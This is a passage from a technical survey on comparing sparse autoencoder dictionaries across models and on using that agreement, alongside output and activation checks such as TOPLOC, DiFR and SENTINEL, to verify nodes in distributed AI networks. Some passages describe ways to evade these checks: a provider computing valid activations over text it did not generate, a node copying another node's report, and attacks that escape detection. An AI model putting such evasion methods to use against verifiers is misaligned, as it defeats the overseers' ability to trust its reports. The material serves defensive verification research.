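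Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is less strict. It keeps the main directions of each dictionary, finds weighted combinations of coordinates in the two spaces that correlate across the paired latents, and averages their correlations.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features by firing correlation and then applied these scores. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was lower, at 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. Middle layers agreed most, and neither model's first layer agreed significantly with any layer of the other model.

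These scores cover only a selected subset of the latents in each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs whose strongest activations fell on spaces, punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, and the filtering raised the scores. The Gemma comparison also used only 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires 50 times per million tokens would be expected to fire about once.

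Small groups of latents get higher SVCCA scores by chance. Between middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, and shuffling the pairs gave 0.15. The 228 latents related to time had an SVCCA of 0.59, and 0.05 after shuffling. Between two generations of Gemma, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, and 0.17 after shuffling, but the difference wasn't significant.

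SAE quality also limits the score. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on each layer of Pythia-70M, using 100 million tokens, and SVCCA between SAEs on the same layer averaged only 0.376. A low score between two models could therefore come entirely from undertrained SAEs, so the baseline from each node's own two runs matters here too.

### Training one SAE on several models

A joint SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each model but one shared list of latents. Latent 50 is therefore the same latent for every model, so the latents don't need matching.

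Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such an SAE on three vision models. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP from images paired with text, and ViT from labelled images. Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick one model at random and encode its activations with its own encoder.
2. Decode the resulting latent values with every model's decoder, and add up the reconstruction errors for all three models.
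3. Update the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

Since one model's latent values have to reconstruct the activations of all three, training favours latents that the models share. To check whether training produced such latents, the researchers counted how often each of the 6,144 latents fired for each model and computed the entropy of the three shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A latent scores 1 if it fires equally often for all three models and 0 if it fires for only one. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, about the score of a latent that fires equally often for two models and never for the third (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63).

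A latent can fire equally often for different models but on different images. Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a latent that fires for one model fires for the other two on the same image patch. This happened 50% to 80% of the time for the hundred or so most important latents, and steadily less often for less important ones. A few latents fired only for DINOv2, including some for converging perspective lines, which fits its training on different views of the same image.

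Decoder cosines are valid for comparing the joint SAE's decoder for one model with an ordinary SAE trained on that model. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, 38% of the joint latents had a match in the ordinary SAE for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. The paper suggests that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. That may be true, but ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds also disagree, and the comparison has no baseline for that disagreement.

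Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, combine the encoders instead of choosing one at random. Both models' activations on a token produce a single set of latent values, from which each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activation. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. To test whether the shared latents aligned the two models, they started with a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama sycophantic. They picked the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it and averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

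### Latents that are live in one model and dead in another

In a joint dictionary, a latent can be live for one model and dead for another. This could reflect a real difference between the models or be a side effect of the sparsity rule.

Crosscoder studies usually measure it from the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_A‖ − ‖d_B‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖))

A value of 1 means that only model A uses the latent, 0 means that only B does, and 0.5 means that the vectors are equally long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined this measure on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They found that an L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways.

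Complete shrinkage happens when the penalty on decoder length reduces a latent's decoder to zero for a model that does contain the latent's concept. Suppose a latent fires with a value of 1, and its concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. With a penalty of λ per unit of decoder length, the best length b for a contribution c minimises (c − b)² + λb, which gives b = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the chat decoder has length 2.5 and the base decoder has length 0, so Δ is 1.

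In **latent decoupling**, a concept that both models share takes up one chat-only latent and one base-only latent that fire together, instead of one shared latent. The L1 penalty adds up the decoder lengths, so it is the same either way and doesn't push training toward the shared latent.

BatchTopK mostly avoids both shrinkage and decoupling. It doesn't directly penalize decoder length, and a decoupled pair takes up two of the limited places for active latents. Minder and colleagues checked this with a test called latent scaling. It finds the multiple of a chat latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model. Running the test separately on the base model's reconstruction error and on its reconstruction distinguishes shrinkage from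 decoupling.

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The BatchTopK latents also affected behaviour as expected. Adding the half with the highest Δ to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on the result closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6% for the half with the lowest Δ. Latent scaling fits one model's decoder vector to another model's activations, so in this form it works only when the models share axes.

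That limit also affects *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026), which compares two separately trained small language models, an ordinary one and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero, and the paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But if the two models' axes are unrelated, even a truly shared latent would have a cosine near zero.

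The paper's remedy forces a group of latents to use the same decoder vector in both models, which makes little sense if the two models' axes differ. The final counts were 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. The ordinary model may really have more latents of its own, but the counts are weak evidence of how much the two models share.

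Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve latents for each model in advance. In their main example, 5% of the latents were exclusive to one model and could reconstruct only that model's activations. On artificial data with known concepts, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Every method learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so a short training run makes models look more alike than they are.

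On the real models, the method found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. To check whether such latents were exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated each latent's decoder vector through it, and asked a language model whether steering with the original and translated vectors had the same effect. The reserved latents failed to transfer more often than the most lopsided latents of a standard crosscoder. Nodes can't use the number of reserved latents to measure how much their models differ, because the designer chooses that number before training.

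*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) instead forces every model to select the same latents. It adds up each latent's pre-activations across all the models, and every model keeps the k latents with the highest totals. It also trains each model's latent values to reconstruct the other models' activations. The experiments used DINO and the image and text halves of CLIP, with 8,192 latents. Label overlap compares the image labels that go with a latent's strongest activations in two models, and 1 means identical.

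| Training method | Dead in all three | Live in one or two | Live in all three | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal SAE | 3.5% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 0.22 |
| Separate selection | 0% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| Separate selection, cross-reconstruction | 0% | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Joint selection | 1.6% | 0.2% | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Joint selection, cross-reconstruction (SPARC) | 15.6% | 0% | 84.4% | 0.80 |

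With separate selection and no cross-reconstruction, 86% of latents were live in all three models, but they had the lowest label overlap. Nothing in that setup makes a latent mean the same thing in different models, so a high share of live latents is not by itself evidence of agreement.

Joint selection can favor a latent that only one model uses strongly. A latent with pre-activations of 6, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three models totals 6.3, so it ranks above a latent with 2 in each, which totals 6. The nodes would then count the first latent as live in all three models. Joint selection also made each model's reconstruction of its own activations somewhat worse in most of the settings that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested. It suits comparisons that need a shared set of latents, while separate selection or reserved latents suit a search for differences between the models.

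Nodes should report how many of a joint dictionary's latents are live in each model, in all models and in none. They should then retrain the dictionary with a different sparsity rule and check which of the latents exclusive to one model remain exclusive.

### Federated averaging

Nodes can also end up with different models when they train one model together. In federated averaging, each client trains a copy of a shared model on its own data, and a server averages the clients' weights and sends the result back. Accuracy often falls when the clients' data differ. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) examines whether averaging destroys the features that clients learned or leaves them in a form the model can't use.

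Ten clients trained on small images in ten classes, with 100 rounds of averaging. In one version, every client had the same mixture of classes; in the other, the mixtures were extremely uneven. For each class, the researchers found the smallest set of channels in the network that could recognise it. The overlap between clients' sets (intersection divided by union) was about 0.80 when the mixtures were the same and about 0.45 when they were uneven.

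The researchers then trained a universal SAE with 2,048 latents on the two averaged models, using activations from the layer just before the final classifier. Of these, 2,021 fired for both models. They tested whether the features were usable by passing one model's features to the other's classifier.

| Features from | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Even-data model | Its own | 68.3% |
| Uneven-data model | Its own | 43.1% |
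| Uneven-data model | Its own, retrained on 200 balanced images | 53.3% |
| Uneven-data model | New linear classifier | 64.7% |
| Uneven-data model, unchanged | Even-data model's | 12.7% |
| Uneven-data model, translated by the SAE | Even-data model's | 59.0% |
| Uneven-data model, aligned by SVCCA | Even-data model's | 66.3% |
| Even-data model, translated by the SAE | Uneven-data model's | 36.5% |

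When the features were passed over unchanged, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Translating them recovered most of the accuracy, so much of the information was still there, but along different axes. The uneven-data model's own classifier did badly even with the other model's features, which suggests that the classifier was the main problem. Retraining it on 200 images still left accuracy 15 points below the even-data model's, so it wasn't the only problem.

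The transfer figures may be somewhat too high. The joint SAE was trained on activations from the test images. The SVCCA result is also higher than that of a new classifier trained directly on the labels, which suggests that the alignment may also have been fitted to the images used to score it. The 2,021 shared latents are weaker evidence than the transfer, because a latent can fire in both models without meaning the same thing.

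The clients' models were also unusually sparse, with 99.9% of weights set to zero during local training, but a repeat with ordinary dense models gave the same pattern. The result hasn't been tested on language models.

### What agreement survives the controls

Chance explains little of the agreement on latents that fire often. Shared text is harder to rule out as a cause, because Heap and colleagues found latents for single tokens even in models with random weights.

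Lan and colleagues tested for this by comparing SAEs on Pythia-70M with SAEs on a copy whose weights, apart from the token embeddings, were random. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. But only 2% to 4% survived when they compared SAEs on trained models, so the gap is smaller than it seems from the 1% figure alone. The control also pairs a random model with a trained one. Comparing two random models would show more directly how much agreement the text alone produces.

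Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, so their score of 0.74 can't show whether different architectures would learn the same features from different text. The vision models in the universal SAE are better evidence on this question, because they differed in training method and data and still shared a substantial core of latents.

Lim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues that recalibrated common measures of similarity between whole models. After recalibration, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours persisted. That study compared data points rather than latents, so it only indirectly supports the pattern in Lan and colleagues' results, where selected groups of latents align well but the full set of distances aligns weakly.

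Nodes can check how much of their agreement comes from the text by scoring simple and complex latents separately. A latent is simple if the current token alone predicts its activation well on held-out text, and complex otherwise. Nodes should compute an agreement score for each group, then compute the same scores for copies of the two models with random weights. Agreement on complex latents that the random copies don't reproduce is the best available evidence that the two models learned the same feature.

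## Using agreement as a consensus check

Researchers measure SAE agreement, but as of December 2026 no published system or experiment appears to use it to accept or reject a node's report. Engineers have built consensus checks for AI systems and measured their error rates, but those checks compare outputs, activations or gradients. The estimates below for SAE-based designs were calculated and have not been tested in trials.

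### Same model or same representation

A consensus check can test whether nodes run the same model, or whether independently trained models represent the same things. The first can be tested without an SAE by comparing a node with a trusted copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The tester asks many times, in several languages, for a one-word answer such as a random number from 1 to 100, then compares the answer frequencies with those from the trusted copy. *TokenPrint* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the model's hidden states. It passes the hidden state at four depths through the model's output layer, which turns each state into a ranked list of tokens, and keeps the top 20.

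When nodes train models independently, there is no trusted copy to compare them against. Firing correlations and joint dictionaries measure how similar the models are, but a low score could result from different concepts, an undertrained SAE or an unlucky seed. The nodes would have to choose a passing score by convention.

If a provider secretly replaces its model with a fine-tuned relative, the two models probably still represent most things alike, so the provider would pass a lenient test of shared representation but fail a test of identity. Nodes should therefore test for identity directly to catch substitution.

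### The fault-tolerance rule

In distributed computing, a faulty node may crash, send false messages, or send different messages to different nodes. A classic result is that a group needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to reach agreement when up to f of them are faulty. In a group of n nodes, up to f may never reply, so the others must be able to decide after n − f replies. But the silent nodes may be working and just slow, in which case f of the replies may come from faulty nodes and only n − 2f from working ones. Replies from working nodes outnumber the rest only if n − 2f > f, so n must be greater than 3f. Tolerating one faulty node therefore takes four nodes, and tolerating two takes seven.

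Kim, Isozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reproducibility and Consensus*, use groups of these sizes when they require more than two thirds of verifiers to agree. If every node must post its report to a public record by a deadline, no node can stall or send different versions to different peers, so 2f + 1 nodes and a simple majority are enough.

Both rules assume that honest nodes give the same answer. According to Kim and colleagues, a consensus protocol must settle on a value if all honest nodes propose it. Four honest nodes with separately trained SAEs propose four different dictionaries, so this guarantee doesn't apply and no dictionary gets more than one vote.

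Voting on smaller questions, such as whether each dictionary contains a particular latent, helps only when each node is more likely than not to give the expected answer. If each of three nodes gives that answer with probability p, independently of the others, a majority gives it with probability 3p² − 2p³. In one of the Kim image experiments, p was 97.7%, and the formula gives 99.84%. But if each node's SAE contained a given latent with a probability of 42%, the overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured, a majority would contain it only 38% of the time.

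### Design (a): each node trains its own SAE

The nodes agree on a training setup, train with different seeds and publish their dictionaries. Each pair of nodes then removes dead latents and computes a shared fraction. This gives each node one score per peer, and the check compares the median of those scores with a pass mark.

Scoring each node by its median agreement with its peers protects honest nodes from a faulty one. Suppose each pair of three honest nodes shares 42% of their latents, and a fourth node trained on the wrong model and shares none. Each honest node has agreement scores of 42%, 42% and 0%, so its median is 42%, while the fourth node's median is 0%. A mean would give the honest nodes only 28%. The median works as long as fewer than half of each honest node's peers are faulty, so tolerating f faulty nodes takes at least 2f + 2 nodes in total.

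This design should catch a node that used the wrong model or submitted a random dictionary. It is much less likely to catch smaller deviations, because the choices honest nodes make also change the score a lot. For example, a node that secretly cut its token budget would look like an honest node that had misread the instructions.

It also takes the most compute of the designs. At the speed that Brzozowski and Chung report for a small model, 500 million tokens would take about two hours on one H100 GPU, and each node needs a second run for its own baseline. The extra compute is easier to justify when the agreement is itself the result. If a developer says that its model has a latent for a dangerous concept, the other nodes can look for that latent in their own dictionaries without needing a pass mark for the whole dictionary.

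### Design (b): nodes look for a reference list of latents

Most of the mismatch in design (a) comes from latents that honest nodes often don't share. A group could avoid them by training many SAEs in advance, choosing 500 stable latents and publishing their decoder vectors. Each new node would then train one SAE and report how many of the 500 have a close match in it.

If each latent reappears with probability 0.95, an honest node should find 500 × 0.95 = 475 of them on average. If the latents reappear independently, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 5. A pass mark of 460, three standard deviations below the average, would then reject roughly one honest node in a thousand.

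The failures are unlikely to be independent, because all 500 tests use the same SAE. A learning rate that is slightly too high or a training run that stops early lowers every latent's chance of passing. Because of the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found, an SAE can also divide a region differently and lose several listed latents at once, though this should affect stable latents less than unstable ones. Their use of the binomial formula is sound because it counts one latent across many independently seeded SAEs, whereas the check counts many latents within one SAE.

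*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses a standard correction for votes whose failures are correlated. If the average correlation between two failures is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and n votes provide only as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 500 latents, even a tiny correlation greatly reduces that number.

| Average correlation between failures | Standard deviation of an honest count | Equivalent number of independent latents |
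|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 334 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 19 |
| 0.16 | 44 | 6 |

The average can mislead too. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who are usually independent but occasionally enter a shared bad state that makes them all more likely to err. The same model fits SAE training. Suppose 95% of honest runs go well and recover 97% of the listed latents, while 5% go badly and recover 57%. Good runs then find about 485 latents and bad runs about 285, so hardly any run scores close to the average, which is still 475. This gives a correlation of 0.16, the last row of the table. With this correlation, a pass mark of 460 rejects about one honest node in 20 instead of one in a thousand.

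A group with enough reference SAEs doesn't have to guess ρ. With 96 SAEs like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, it could use 48 to choose the list of latents, then count how many of them appear in each of the other 48. The spread of those 48 counts includes the effect of any correlation. That spread applies only to nodes that use the same model, layer and training setup as the reference runs.

### Design (c): all nodes run one frozen SAE

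If every node uses the same trained SAE on the same text, differences in training seeds no longer matter. Honest nodes that run the same model should report nearly the same active latents, so voting designs become usable again. This design tests whether the nodes run the same model and gives no evidence about what independent training would find.

The agreement score is high even for unrelated codes because almost every latent is zero on any given token. In a TopK SAE with 64 active latents out of 16,384, two codes with no active latent in common differ in 128 positions and agree on the other 16,256, which is 99.2%. Two random codes would share only 64 × 64 / 16,384 = 0.25 active latents on average. Comparing only the active sets gives a usable scale, so the last column below divides the number of latents active in both codes by the number active in either.

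| Active latents in common | Agreement over all positions | Overlap of active sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 0% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 33% |
| 60 | 99.95% | 88% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% |

Honest nodes won't always reach 100% agreement, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) measured this effect on raw activations by comparing the 128 largest entries of a model's last hidden layer. Honest runs with different GPUs and attention software disagreed on at most 25 of the 128 entries, whereas runs of different models disagreed on at least 122. The honest disagreements came from entries close to the cut-off, and the mismatch rate fell as the set grew. A TopK SAE has the same kind of cut-off, and its mismatch rate may be higher because it compares only 64 latents. Nodes could reduce the problem by counting a mismatch only when one of the top 32 latents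 on one node is missing from the top 64 on the other.

An SAE code with 64 active latents takes 240 bytes, at 14 bits for each index and 16 for each value, compared with 8,192 bytes for a raw activation of 4,096 two-byte numbers. If nodes report the code for one token in 32, this averages 7.5 bytes per token, about the same as TOPLOC. But the code detects changes in the activation less well than its size suggests, because the 64 active encoder vectors on any one token span at most 64 dimensions. A small change orthogonal to these vectors doesn't affect the reported values unless it switches a latent on or off.

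Random projections don't have this blind spot. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier multiply each activation by the same random matrix, which compresses it to a few numbers while roughly preserving distances. Two output tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization (storing a model's weights at low precision to save money) almost perfectly. So an SAE is not the best tool for noticing that something has changed, but the latents that differ may have descriptions that show the nodes what kind of text or concept the two models handle differently.

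Karvonen and colleagues point out another limit of any check on internal states. Matching activations show that the correct model can process the text in this way, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could take text from anywhere and run the correct model over it to produce valid activations. That would at least remove the usual motive of saving money, since the provider would still have to run the correct model.

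### Setting the pass mark

Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds from examples of both honest and deviant behaviour. Nodes could adapt the method to any of the SAE designs.

1. Collect scores from honest pairs, covering every setup that the group is willing to accept.
2. Collect scores from known deviants, such as SAEs trained on the wrong layer, on a quantized model, on a fine-tuned relative or with a tenth of the agreed tokens. A copy of the model with random weights is a useful extreme case.
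3. Choose a false-alarm rate and put the pass mark where that share of honest pairs would fail.
4. On pairs that played no part in steps 1 to 3, measure the share of deviants that fail. This is the check's power.

Suppose honest pairs in design (a) average 0.42, while pairs with a particular kind of deviant average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The table shows what happens when the pass mark is set so that 1% of honest pairs fail, assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed.

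| Standard deviation of honest scores | Pass mark | Deviants that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.37 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 5% |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 18% |
| 0.06 | 0.28 | 74% |

The deviants are equally bad in every row, but the honest nodes become more varied, so the pass mark has to drop to let them through. If the two distributions coincided, the check would fail 1% of deviants and 1% of honest nodes, which is no better than failing 1% of nodes at random.

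On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues tested a check that compares output tokens. When they pooled honest runs from two types of GPU, the check still caught 4-bit quantization but could not reliably catch a sampling temperature of 1.1 in place of the specified 1.0. When the verifier and the provider used the same hardware and software, it also caught the temperature change after a few thousand tokens.

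They also had to decide what counted as honest. One inference library ran the correct model but differed from the others about as much as a cheaper, compressed setup did, so they left it out of the main pool. Nodes comparing SAEs would face many such choices. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens may be an honest effort, but accepting it widens the honest range and lets more deviating SAEs pass. Stricter rules for data, seeds and token budgets narrow the range, but each added rule brings the check closer to recomputation.

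The number of honest pairs also matters. Ten SAEs give 45 pairs, which is too few to locate the lowest 1%. The 96 SAEs in the Gerasimov experiments give 4,560 pairs, but every SAE appears in 95 of them, so one poor run affects many scores. Nodes should therefore resample whole SAEs rather than pairs when they estimate how uncertain the pass mark is.

A 1% false-alarm rate isn't right for every group. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) chooses thresholds using a model fitted to the votes of 28 language models. In that model, the best threshold depends on how common bad cases are and how serious each kind of mistake is. In a network of 1,000 nodes with 10 dishonest ones, a check with 95% power and 1% false alarms would flag about 10 dishonest nodes and 10 honest ones. That is a poor result if a flag leads to a fine, but it may be acceptable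 if a flag leads to a second test.

### Checks on outputs and raw activations

Gaia is a network in which people run language models on their own machines, called nodes, and sell access to the models. Nodes in one group promise to run the same model and knowledge base, and a group can have more than 1,000 nodes. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check in which validators ask every node the same questions, turn the answers into embedding vectors and flag any node whose answers lie far from the rest. Flagged nodes may lose rewards or money they have deposited. The method assumes that most nodes are honest.

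Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on three open models, asking each model 20 factual questions 25 times each. They report that the average answers of two models lay 32 to 65 times as far apart as the scatter within one model's answers. This ratio exaggerates the margin because, by their formulas, the distance adds up differences over all 1,536 coordinates of the embedding, while the scatter is an average per coordinate. Added up the same way, the largest scatter is 0.0062 × √1,536, or 0.24, compared with distances of 0.16 to 0.31 between models. Averaging 25 answers reduces the scatter to about 0.05, so the models are probably still distinguishable, but by a much smaller factor. The experiment also had no honest nodes running the same model on different hardware, so it can't give a false-alarm rate.

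*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) protects the training of a model whose layers are split into stages on untrusted machines. Trusted verifier nodes between the stages keep a running average of the activations and gradients, and flag a worker whose signals stray too far from that average on any of four distance measures. The thresholds are set during the first 1,000 training steps, when only honest workers take part, and adjusted afterwards to limit the false-alarm rate.

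The running average was essential. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared workers with the current average instead, only 23% of the workers flagged were malicious. The full method caught nearly all attacks on activations in the main experiment but completely missed some attacks on gradients, including random sign flips. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks small enough to escape detection do little harm. The undetected sign flips did raise the final loss from 3.82 to as much as 3.99, though other attacks pushed it above 10 when the verifiers were switched off. Detection also varied with scale, and on a 1.2-billion-parameter model the check caught none of the workers who added noise to their activations.

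SENTINEL bans a worker only after five mild violations, and 100 clean steps cancel one violation. Repeated testing reduces false alarms with little extra compute when each test provides new evidence. It wouldn't help much in design (b), because testing one SAE against the same list twice gives the same result. To provide new evidence, the node would have to train again with a new seed.

The simplest approach is replicated computation, in which several nodes repeat the task and vote. Kim and colleagues ran image models on a mixed set of GPUs and compared the images using perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when an image changes little. For two of the models, the images agreed with the most common code 97.7% and 98.1% of the time. With those rates, the binomial formula gives 99.84% and 99.89% for a majority of three verifiers, matching the figures Kim and colleagues report. For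 text, each of five language models gave identical output on four machines when it chose the most probable tokens instead of sampling. That result may not hold at scale. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical runs of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, also without sampling, produced 80 different outputs.

| Check | Reported errors | Cost | What an SAE could add |
|---|---|---|---|
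| Gaia peer comparison | No false-alarm or miss rates | 25 answers per question from each node in the test | A description of how a deviant model differs, if nodes expose their activations |
| SENTINEL | 92% of malicious workers caught and 84% of flags correct, with mixed attacks on one dataset | Trusted verifiers, which can run on ordinary processors, and an honest warm-up | Little, because the model keeps changing and a frozen SAE would go out of date |
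| Replicated computation | Three verifiers confirm an honest image 99.84% of the time; a guessed image passes less than 0.03% of the time | Every task run several times | A readable account of where two runs diverge |
| TOPLOC | None in the tests, but the margin was small for 8-bit precision | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one fast re-run by the validator | Named latents in place of numbered coordinates |
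| DiFR on activations | Near-perfect detection of 4-bit quantization from 2 tokens | A few bytes per token, and one fast re-run by the verifier | The same, with weaker detection |

An SAE is therefore most useful as a second stage. After a check on raw activations, which takes little compute, finds that two nodes differ, a frozen SAE helps people work out what the difference means. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that duplicating training work takes half of a network's resources, so an SAE check that requires each node to train from scratch would have to provide much more than detection.

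### Objections

A node can pass an agreement check by copying another node's report instead of doing the work, so nodes should commit to their reports before they see anyone else's.

Agreement also doesn't make a report correct. Three nodes may find the same latent, give it the same description and all be wrong about what it does. If they all train on general web text, they may all miss a refusal latent and agree that the model has no refusal direction. Agreement could still support the narrower claim that a result does not depend on one party's seed or honesty. To show that a report is correct, the nodes need evidence beyond comparing dictionaries, such as whether switching the latent off changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts.

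Shared errors are a deeper problem, because several opinions are worth more than one only if they are independent. Recent studies suggest that language models' answers are less independent than one would expect from the number of developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

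The pattern appears in newer models as well. Hossain and colleagues measured how correlated the errors were among ten judges, made from five language models with two different prompts each, that chose the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56, and the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. If the correlation is ρ, adding more judges of the same kind can never provide more evidence than 1/ρ independent judges, which is about five for the first group and fewer than two for the second.

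Majority voting can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These studies concern final answers, not SAE latents, and nobody appears to have measured whether errors correlate between nodes' SAEs. But there are good reasons to expect that they do. Nodes that analyse the same model all inherit its quirks, and they usually share a training method, a code library and much of their text. For nodes with different models, Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that similar internal representations may explain the shared errors. If that is right, high agreement between two models' dictionaries may be a warning that the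 models will make the same errors.

Shared causes also undermine the choice of f in the fault-tolerance rule. Suppose each node fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, a group of four will have two or more faulty nodes 1.4% of the time, and a group of seven will have three or more only 0.4% of the time. If the failures all come from a bug in a library that every node uses, the whole group fails together 5% of the time, regardless of its size.

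Consensus can still work when the models' errors are different enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between independently trained models can pick correct answers better than a trained verifier can, and that the decisive condition is low correlation between the models' errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six frontier models alone.

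Nodes comparing SAEs could similarly use different text, activation functions and code, and accept that their raw agreement will fall. They could then estimate shared errors on a small set of cases with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues advise. These could be artificial activations built from known features, or a model that a trusted party has trained to show a specific behaviour. If every node misses the same planted feature, their agreement on other features deserves less weight.
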